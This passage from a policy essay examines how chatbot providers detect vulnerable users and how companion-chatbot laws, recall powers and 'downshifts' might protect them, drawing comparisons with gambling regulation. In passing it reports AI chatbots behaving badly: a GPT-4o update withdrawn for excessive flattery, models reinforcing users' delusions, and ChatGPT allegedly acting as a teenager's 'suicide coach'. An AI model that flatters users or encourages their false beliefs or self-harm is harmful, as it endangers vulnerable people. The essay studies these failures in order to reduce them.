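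Ash's live detector, which is separate from the auditor, missed more. It had caught 456 of the 800 conversations that the auditor flagged across the whole audit. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. If all 456 were genuine cases, the live detector caught about 85 per cent of those the audit found. The researchers did not test whether either system could detect delusions or mania, so these figures are of little use for judging cases like the bereaved man's.

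Software also does worse when people are indirect. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96 per cent of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but to only 52 per cent of implicit ones. Explicit statements don't always lead to action either. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests of the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. The testers talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The testers could not tell whether the software had missed their messages or OpenAI had noticed them and decided not to act. Either way, teenagers with new accounts might get less protection than their parents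 expect.

### Guessing a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The software uses information such as the account's age, when the person uses it and the age they have given. It classed minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*.

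No comparable figure for adults seems to be public, so suppose the detector wrongly classes 5 per cent of them as minors. On a service with 1 million minors and 9 million adults, it would identify 880,000 minors, miss 120,000 and put 450,000 adults in the teenagers' version. About two-thirds of the users it flagged would be minors, whereas only 12 per cent of the flags in the suicide example were correct. This detector does better, despite making both kinds of error more often, because minors are much more common than people planning suicide.

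Mistakes about age are also easier to correct than mistakes about suicide risk, because an adult can prove his age but has no document proving that he is not suicidal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that an adult mistaken for a minor may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video.

The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, may be harder to correct, since a teenager who wants the adult version has no reason to report it. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. OpenAI's age-prediction system never moved them to the teenagers' version, even after testers said that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Since the company had received this information, a court would have little difficulty saying that it ought to have known.

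### How bookmakers look for harm

British gambling operators already have to look for vulnerable customers. The Gambling Commission requires online operators to monitor indicators of harm, including how much customers spend, how long they gamble and what they tell staff. Since February 2025, operators must also check for financial vulnerability when a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) pass £150 in 30 days. They search public records for signs of serious money trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court judgments.

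The check is cheap and intrudes very little, but it finds people late. A man can lose his savings and borrow from his family for years before a creditor takes him to court. Lee Gibson lost about £12,300 a month on Betfair, so he would have crossed the threshold for a check almost at once. But he was paying with money from his houses, so a search for debts that had gone to court might have found nothing.

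Betting records can reveal problem gambling earlier. The Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* describes Neccton, a system the American bookmaker Fanatics uses to score customers on dozens of indicators. For example, frequently cancelling withdrawals raises a customer's score. Staff review the accounts that cause concern and decide whether to contact or suspend the customer. Fanatics gave no figures on how often the scores are right or whether the reviews reduce harm.

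In 2023, William Murch and colleagues published a study that tested similar methods on more than 9,000 customers of Quebec's state gambling website, who had answered a questionnaire about gambling problems. Given one customer with a probable problem and one without, their best model scored the first higher more than 80 per cent of the time. The model is useful for deciding which accounts to review first, but far from reliable enough to close accounts automatically.

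It is also hard to know when such software is wrong. According to evidence at the inquest into Luke Ashton's death, Betfair's algorithm had rated him a low-risk customer. The coroner and Mr Justice Swift reached different conclusions about whether he had a gambling disorder, so it is unclear whether the rating was wrong.

Bookmakers have one advantage over chatbot providers, in that the people they are looking for are less rare. Suppose 5 per cent of an operator's customers have a gambling disorder. If a detector caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, 83 per cent of the customers it flagged would have the disorder. The equivalent figure for suicidal planning is 12 per cent. Chatbot providers have much better information about each user, but they need very good information because they are looking for so few people.

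### The costs of looking

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the detector in the example would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. If trained staff spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 27,000 full-time reviewers. Nearly nine in ten of the conversations they read would come from users who had shown no sign of planning suicide. Many would be about divorces, illnesses and quarrels that the users had told nobody else about. A company would probably raise the threshold for flagging to save money, and would then miss more users who had shown signs of planning suicide.

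European and British law gives extra protection to information about health. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data because the orders allowed conclusions about the customers' health. A note that a user may be manic would be a much clearer case of health data. A company needs a specific legal ground to hold health data, such as the person's explicit consent, and few people in a manic episode would agree that the note was right. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for protecting people at risk of harm who cannot protect themselves, when asking for consent would be impossible or would defeat the purpose. That could cover a suicidal user once the company has found him, but it is a weaker basis for scanning everyone else's conversations to find him.

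The law also requires personal data to be accurate. If the provider stored the detector's results as facts, about 88 per cent of its records labelling users as suicidal would be wrong. The wrong records could still harm users if hackers stole them, or if a husband's lawyers demanded them in a custody dispute.

A company might also use what it learns about users' vulnerability to make money. Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher who has helped build such systems, told the Washington Examiner that gambling companies could use the same models to find the customers who respond best to promotions. A grief detector would likewise be profitable for the company whose companion chatbot sold upgrades to widows.

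Needless escalation can harm the people it is meant to protect. Police officers sometimes hurt or kill people in a mental health crisis, and even a calm police visit can lead to someone losing a job or a tenancy. Telling a relative is usually less dangerous, but not when a woman is desperate because of her husband and he is the one told. OpenAI's Trusted Contact reduces that risk by letting users choose whom it tells. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a policy mainly about violence, commits the company to involving the police only "when appropriate".

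People may hide their distress if they know that a provider is trying to detect it. They already do this with doctors. In a study of 35 consultations with British general practitioners that Peart and colleagues cite, only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss. Chatbots may have an advantage, because in another study people were less afraid of disclosing things to a virtual interviewer when they believed that no human was controlling it. Providers would lose some of that advantage if users learned that a stranger might read what they wrote. The detector could then become less accurate, and the users who stopped confiding would include some of the 1,500 it was meant to find.

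### Adjusting a reply without keeping a record

A chatbot can avoid some of these problems by changing its tone without labelling users or keeping a record of their vulnerability. It has to read a message to answer it, so it can respond more carefully to a man who mentions orders from his dead brother, much as a shop assistant speaks more gently to a crying customer. If the chatbot has misjudged him, he gets one overcautious reply and can correct it in his next message.

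The Ash audit supports this argument. In 77 of the 80 conversations that the live detector missed, the chatbot itself had directed the user to crisis services. One user had explained that she used a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When she later used only the code, the detector missed it, but the chatbot used her earlier explanation to interpret it and offered help.

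This approach also makes detection and uniform design less distinct, because every user has the same chatbot, but the provider has designed it to respond differently depending on what each user says.

A chatbot has to notice that something is wrong, and most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested did so much less reliably when the worrying details came one at a time. It also cannot connect a conversation in March with one in April unless the provider stores something from the first. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company does this with "safety summaries". A model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT consults them in later conversations if they become relevant. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

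In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases, the changes improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often ChatGPT still fails. Users did not noticeably prefer ordinary replies written without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for mistakes about very sensitive matters. They cover only suicide, self-harm and violence, so they would not help the woman with bipolar disorder who wanted to sell her house.

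Storing nothing also has a legal drawback. If a chatbot changes its tone without recording why, a family may find it hard to prove what the company knew. A company worried about lawsuits might store nothing for that reason and describe this as respect for privacy. Regulators should therefore expect companies that keep no notes about individuals to publish test results for the whole system.

### The figures that would settle the question

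Only providers can produce most of the missing evidence. To learn how many people a detector misses, clinicians have to read conversations that it did not flag. If one user in 667 shows signs of suicidal planning, clinicians would have to review conversations from about 67,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 cases. They could review fewer users by sampling more heavily from conversations that the detector scored as slightly suspicious, then adjusting the results to match the whole population.

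The error rates should cover psychosis and mania separately from suicide, since a detector may be good at one and useless at another. They should also be broken down by language, age and sex. Peart and colleagues cite an American survey in which men reported more anger, risk-taking and substance misuse than women. When the survey's researchers counted these as symptoms of depression, men were about as likely as women to be depressed. Software trained on the usual symptoms could therefore miss many depressed men.

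Detecting vulnerable users accurately may not help them. To test whether it does, a provider could give every flagged user a gentler reply, also ask a random half of them directly whether they are in danger, and compare how the two groups fared. It should also record how many people stopped confiding afterwards, and what happened whenever it contacted a relative or the police. If asking identified many people in danger and drove few away, courts could reasonably expect every large provider to do it. If asking mostly led frightened people to keep quiet, providers would do better to make the ordinary reply safer for everyone.

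## Fitting rules for one activity to a service used for everything

A bookmaker can stop taking bets from a customer it finds is in trouble. When a chatbot provider finds a user in trouble, it has to decide which part of his use is harmful before it can stop that part, because the chatbot may also be helping him with his tax return and job applications, sometimes in the same conversation.

The protections for gamblers depend on five conditions. Betting is a distinct activity, so everyone can tell when it is happening. The operator knows who its customers are, and it needs a licence, which a regulator can revoke. It can measure at least one sign of trouble, the money a customer loses. Finally, customers who are turned away lose little that they need.

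### Testing the five conditions

A bet has a stake, odds and a result, so software can easily recognise one. Nothing similar marks the point where advice about an essay becomes emotional support. Legislators can still define some features, such as erotic role-play or long-term memory, and can write rules about them more easily than rules about companionship.

Unlike bookmakers, chatbot providers generally don't check who their users are, and new laws don't require them to. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires providers to check users' ages before offering certain features. But they must offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and they must delete the information straight afterwards. This protects privacy, but it also means a provider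 could learn that a user is an adult without learning that he excluded himself last month under another email address.

Chatbot providers need no licence comparable to a bookmaker's, so a regulator has less power over them. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, suggests enforcing rules through app stores instead, since Apple and Google could remove chatbots that break them. She also notes that the United States has restricted online gambling by pressuring payment companies. Both methods would work less well for general-purpose chatbots, because people can reach them through a web browser and many users pay nothing.

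Money lost is an imperfect sign of trouble, as Lee Gibson's case showed, but a chatbot provider has no equivalent. The obvious substitute is heavy use, which can also be harmless. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, describes in *AI Chatbots* (2026) a study of 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. Their logs held more than 390,000 messages, about 20,000 per person. A programmer might exchange as many with a chatbot at work and come to no harm, so a limit on messages would restrict the programmer as well as the people at risk.

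Refusing service can also harm users. When OpenAI toned down the simulated emotion in ChatGPT, some users reported feeling loss, and Fraser and colleagues note that Replika's attempt to reduce overdependence had similar results. The people most attached to a chatbot are likely to suffer most when it changes, and they may be the ones the change was meant to protect.

A companion app with paying subscribers comes closer to meeting the conditions, because it mostly does one thing and has its customers' card details. Rules based on gambling law would suit it better than they suit ChatGPT, but most emotional use of chatbots happens outside such apps.

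### How much chatbot use is personal

The answer depends on whether one counts messages or people. In 2025 the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about a million ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4 per cent were games and role-play. Anthropic reported a similar figure for Claude that year, with users seeking emotional support, personal advice or companionship in 2.9 per cent of conversations.

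Surveys give much higher figures. According to JCOTS, a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that 14 per cent of all adults use them for companionship or emotional support. That is more than a quarter of chatbot users. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that about a third of its respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year.

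The two kinds of figure are compatible. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a week, and 30 of them each send six about their feelings. Then 30 per cent of users seek emotional support, but only 1.8 per cent of messages are about feelings. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even 1.9 per cent would be more than 340 million messages a week.

Some claims about emotional use are less reliable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes an article's claim that sexual role-play was the second most popular use in a million ChatGPT logs. Those logs came from people who used the chatbot for free through a research site, and they are probably not typical users. JCOTS cites another study that ranked therapy and companionship first, but it was based on online posts, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot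 that comforted them than about one that helped with routine work.

General-purpose chatbots account for most of this emotional use. Among the people in the British survey who had sought emotional support from AI, only 5 per cent had used a product marketed for companionship. ChatGPT was the most popular "companion" in a separate British survey of teenagers.

JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain nothing by separating companion chatbots from other chatbots, but its own evidence is more mixed. In one test with simulated teenagers in a health crisis, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time, and companion chatbots only 22 per cent, so companion chatbots may need stricter rules. But if 95 of every 100 such conversations took place on general-purpose chatbots and 20 per cent of those went wrong, there would be 19 failures on general-purpose chatbots and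 about four on companion chatbots. A law that covered only companion chatbots would then miss more than 80 per cent of the failures.

### From homework to a crisis

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to acting as his "suicide coach" over several months. JCOTS describes a six-month study in which participants often made a similar, gradual shift from a task to something more intimate, which the researchers called "relational drift". Some became dependent or isolated.

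The change can also happen within one evening. Suppose a 19-year-old student asks a chatbot to check the structure of a history essay. An hour later she mentions that it is her third late essay this term, asks how to tell her parents that she may fail, and adds that they would be better off without her. Then she asks for a stronger final paragraph.

On its own, the request for a final paragraph is ordinary homework help, so software that classified only her latest message would miss the danger. So would software that classified the conversation only when it began. The chatbot can detect the danger only if it takes account of everything she has written and recognises that a conversation can be about an essay and a crisis at once.

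### What counts as a companion chatbot

Whether the law protects this student may depend on how it defines a companion chatbot. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), part of the state's first companion law, covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". To qualify, a system must remember earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed for" improving efficiency or giving research or technical assistance.

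It is unclear whether ChatGPT meets this definition. It can remember users and discuss their personal lives. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT mainly as a tool, and point to the 1.9 per cent figure. New York's attorney general could reply that Sam Altman has said ChatGPT may "act like a friend" if the user wants it to. Fraser and colleagues, who quote his remark, think New York should resolve the doubt by including ChatGPT. Basing the definition on marketing is also a weakness, because a company can change its advertising without changing its chatbot.

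The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers a system that answers people in a human-like way, adapts to what they write and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts chatbots "used only for" tasks such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT almost certainly falls within the law's definition, because it can do everything the definition describes and people use it for much more than work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that, outside the exemptions, whether the law covers a chatbot does not depend on its purpose.

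New York's 2026 law on minors is broader than either. It covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which plainly includes ChatGPT. A customer service bot or a research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. But the 2025 law still applies to adults, so a 19-year-old student in New York might have no protection, although a 17-year-old would clearly be protected.

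In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that most of the 12 laws cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

### Purpose, capability and conversation

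These laws use three tests. One is the purpose for which the company built or sold the product. Illinois, for example, bans chatbots designed to provide therapy. A company can find out before launch whether such a rule applies, and customers can too. But a rule based on purpose would not help the student, because she was using a general-purpose product for homework.

Capability rules apply to chatbots based on what they could do. They work well for deciding which companies the law covers, but they become very strict if the law bans every chatbot that is capable of harm. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that it might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no provider can promise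 that a general-purpose model will never say something harmful. In September 2026 he signed a law that instead makes developers assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

A rule about the conversation applies when the user or the chatbot says something that calls for a response. California combines two of the tests. Its law covers chatbots based on their capability and requires them to refer users to help when they express suicidal thoughts. This would protect the student if she spoke plainly enough for the software to recognize what she meant.

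New York's 2026 law also applies at the level of the conversation, banning 12 "unsafe" features if they appear "at any point" in an exchange with a minor. Some of the bans could prevent a chatbot from helping. One covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a 16-year-old mentions during a maths exercise that he hasn't slept for days, a chatbot that asks how he is feeling might violate this ban. Another bars the chatbot from using information about a child's health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, that would stop ChatGPT from using OpenAI's safety summaries to recall that a child had been suicidal the day before.

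The exemption for narrow tools has a similar flaw. A maths tutor qualifies only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a company could escape the law by building a tutor that ignores a child who says she wants to die. The attorney general can make rules under the law, and could use them to let exempt tools show a crisis message, check on the child's safety and keep a record of earlier danger.

### The Brookings proposal for recalls

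Bernstein wants the United States to treat companion chatbots, including the companion features of ChatGPT, as a public health problem. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms, and a regulator could order a recall. Software now counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would judge it by its effect on health instead, so a company could not avoid regulation by describing its product as entertainment.

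She argues that proposals to ban companion chatbots for children are really recalls, because a company could bring a chatbot back once it was safe. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, since makers know that a regulator can force one. A chatbot recall could also be quick. Carmakers already fix some defects with remote software updates, and a chatbot provider could disable a harmful feature the same way. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering.

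The main objection is that approval before launch suits medicines better than chatbots. Penicillin can kill someone who is allergic to it, but regulators allow it because a doctor asks about allergies before prescribing it. Nobody asks a similar question before a person uses a chatbot. A company would also struggle to prove that a product with thousands of uses does not displace relationships, and a trial large enough to detect rare harms could take longer than the few months before the company replaces the model.

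Bernstein partly answers this objection by pointing out that a refusal need not be final. More than a third of American drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But the delay remains, and it could also hold back an improvement. If a new model reinforced delusions half as often as the old one, a year's wait for approval would leave users with the more dangerous version.

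A recall power is easier to defend, provided the regulator uses it against a particular defect. If tests showed that an update had made a chatbot much more likely to agree with delusional users, the provider could restore the previous version and most people would barely notice. Withdrawing the whole chatbot would also take away the student's help with her essay and the comfort that most of the bereaved users received.

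### Downshifts for users in crisis

Data & Society, an American research institute, proposes rules for conversations with chatbots. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research with users, clinicians and developers. Users said they turned to general-purpose chatbots when they were alone and upset, and knew that no human was answering. Oduro therefore expects little from notices saying that a chatbot is not a person. She would prefer states to require changes in how chatbots behave with users of every age.

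Oduro's main proposal is a "downshift", a change in the chatbot's behaviour that makes an exchange less intense. The chatbot would have to recognise signs such as escalating despair or psychosis, respond with a downshift that clinicians had helped to design and test, and direct the user clearly to human help. She would also require downshifts after a certain time, even if the user showed no signs of a crisis.

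She leaves the details open. With the student, the chatbot might stop suggesting improvements to the essay, write more briefly and plainly, and ask whether she is safe and whether anyone is at home. With a man who believed he was receiving secret messages, it might stop adding to his theory and ask how he had been sleeping.

A user may experience a downshift as rejection. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may need more attention, and a chatbot that suddenly turns brief and formal could confirm her belief that nobody wants to listen. A downshift based on time would also affect a woman who is getting through a bad night by talking in the same way as a man whose delusions are growing. Nobody appears to have tested downshifts in a trial with people in crisis.

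Clinicians could reduce the danger by having the chatbot stop flattering the user, playing a character or elaborating on a false belief, while still answering for as long as the user wanted to talk. Mistakes would do fairly little harm, since a novelist whose dialogue triggered these limits could explain what she was writing.

### Makers, deployers and downloadable models

Suppose one company trains a model, a second uses it to build a study app, and the student writes to the app. California places its duties on whoever makes the companion platform available to users, and New York on whoever operates or provides the chatbot. Here, that is the company behind the app. The company that trained the model has no duties to her under these laws unless it also provides the chatbot she uses.

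This makes sense for responding to a crisis, because the app's company can see the conversation and may know how old she is, while the model's maker may know neither. It makes less sense for a model's tendency to agree with false beliefs, which comes largely from training. A small app company can add instructions and filters, but it may be unable to retrain the model or even find out how the maker tested it.

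Each company should be responsible for what it controls. The maker should test the model with simulated vulnerable users and give the results to its business customers. The deployer should handle crises and keep the maker's safeguards in place. If the deployer retrains the model to be more affectionate, it should be responsible for the result. The EU's Product Liability Directive already works roughly like this. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer.

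Deployers may also notice harm that makers cannot. Bernstein asks whether schools should have to report on AI tutors that act as companions to their pupils. A teacher might see that a boy had stopped talking to his friends, which would not appear in any log. But a duty to report would burden a small school, and a simple way to send complaints to the maker might achieve most of the benefit.

None of this works well when a user downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. No company sees the conversation, so nobody can respond to a crisis, and the maker cannot update or recall the copy. The European directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

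Australia has tried to reach these models through the sites that distribute them. Its online safety code covers platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must report to the regulator, give users a way to complain, and enforce terms that require their customers to obey Australian law. Fraser and colleagues recommend this approach to other countries because these sites can influence both the companies that make models and those that build on them. The approach could stop a site from openly offering a model trained to encourage self-harm, but it would do little about copies already downloaded. Protection for people using those copies depends mainly on how the maker trained the model before release, and a skilled user can undo some of that training.

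### What would show that a conversation-based rule works

If the rule works, the student should get equally good help from ChatGPT, a study app and a companion chatbot. A regulator could test this by running the same scripted conversations through all three. Some would begin with homework and gradually turn into a crisis, and others would contain alarming words for innocent reasons, such as an essay on *Hamlet*. The rule would pass if every product detected most of the crises and let nearly all the innocent conversations continue.

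Oduro would also require companies to tell the state's attorney general or another responsible agency how many crises their systems detected in real conversations, how often the systems were wrong and how long it took to connect a user with human help. California's annual reports will cover only the number of referrals and the company's protocols, not error rates.

Researchers could then look for an effect on users' health by comparing states, since the five laws with broad definitions take effect in 2027. Deaths would be a poor measure. Those five states have about 17 million people and probably between 2,000 and 3,000 suicides a year. Preventing 1 per cent of them would save 20 to 30 lives, but chance alone can easily change the total by 50 from one year to the next. Providers may also offer the same chatbot in every state, leaving nothing to compare.

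Releasing the new behaviour, or any safer model, to a random half of users first would be more informative. A week after a crisis, researchers could ask consenting users in both halves whether they had spoken to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trusted. If 20 per cent had done so with the old behaviour and 25 per cent with the new, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to count users who stopped using the chatbot or didn't reply, because otherwise a rule that drove the most distressed users away could appear to have helped them.
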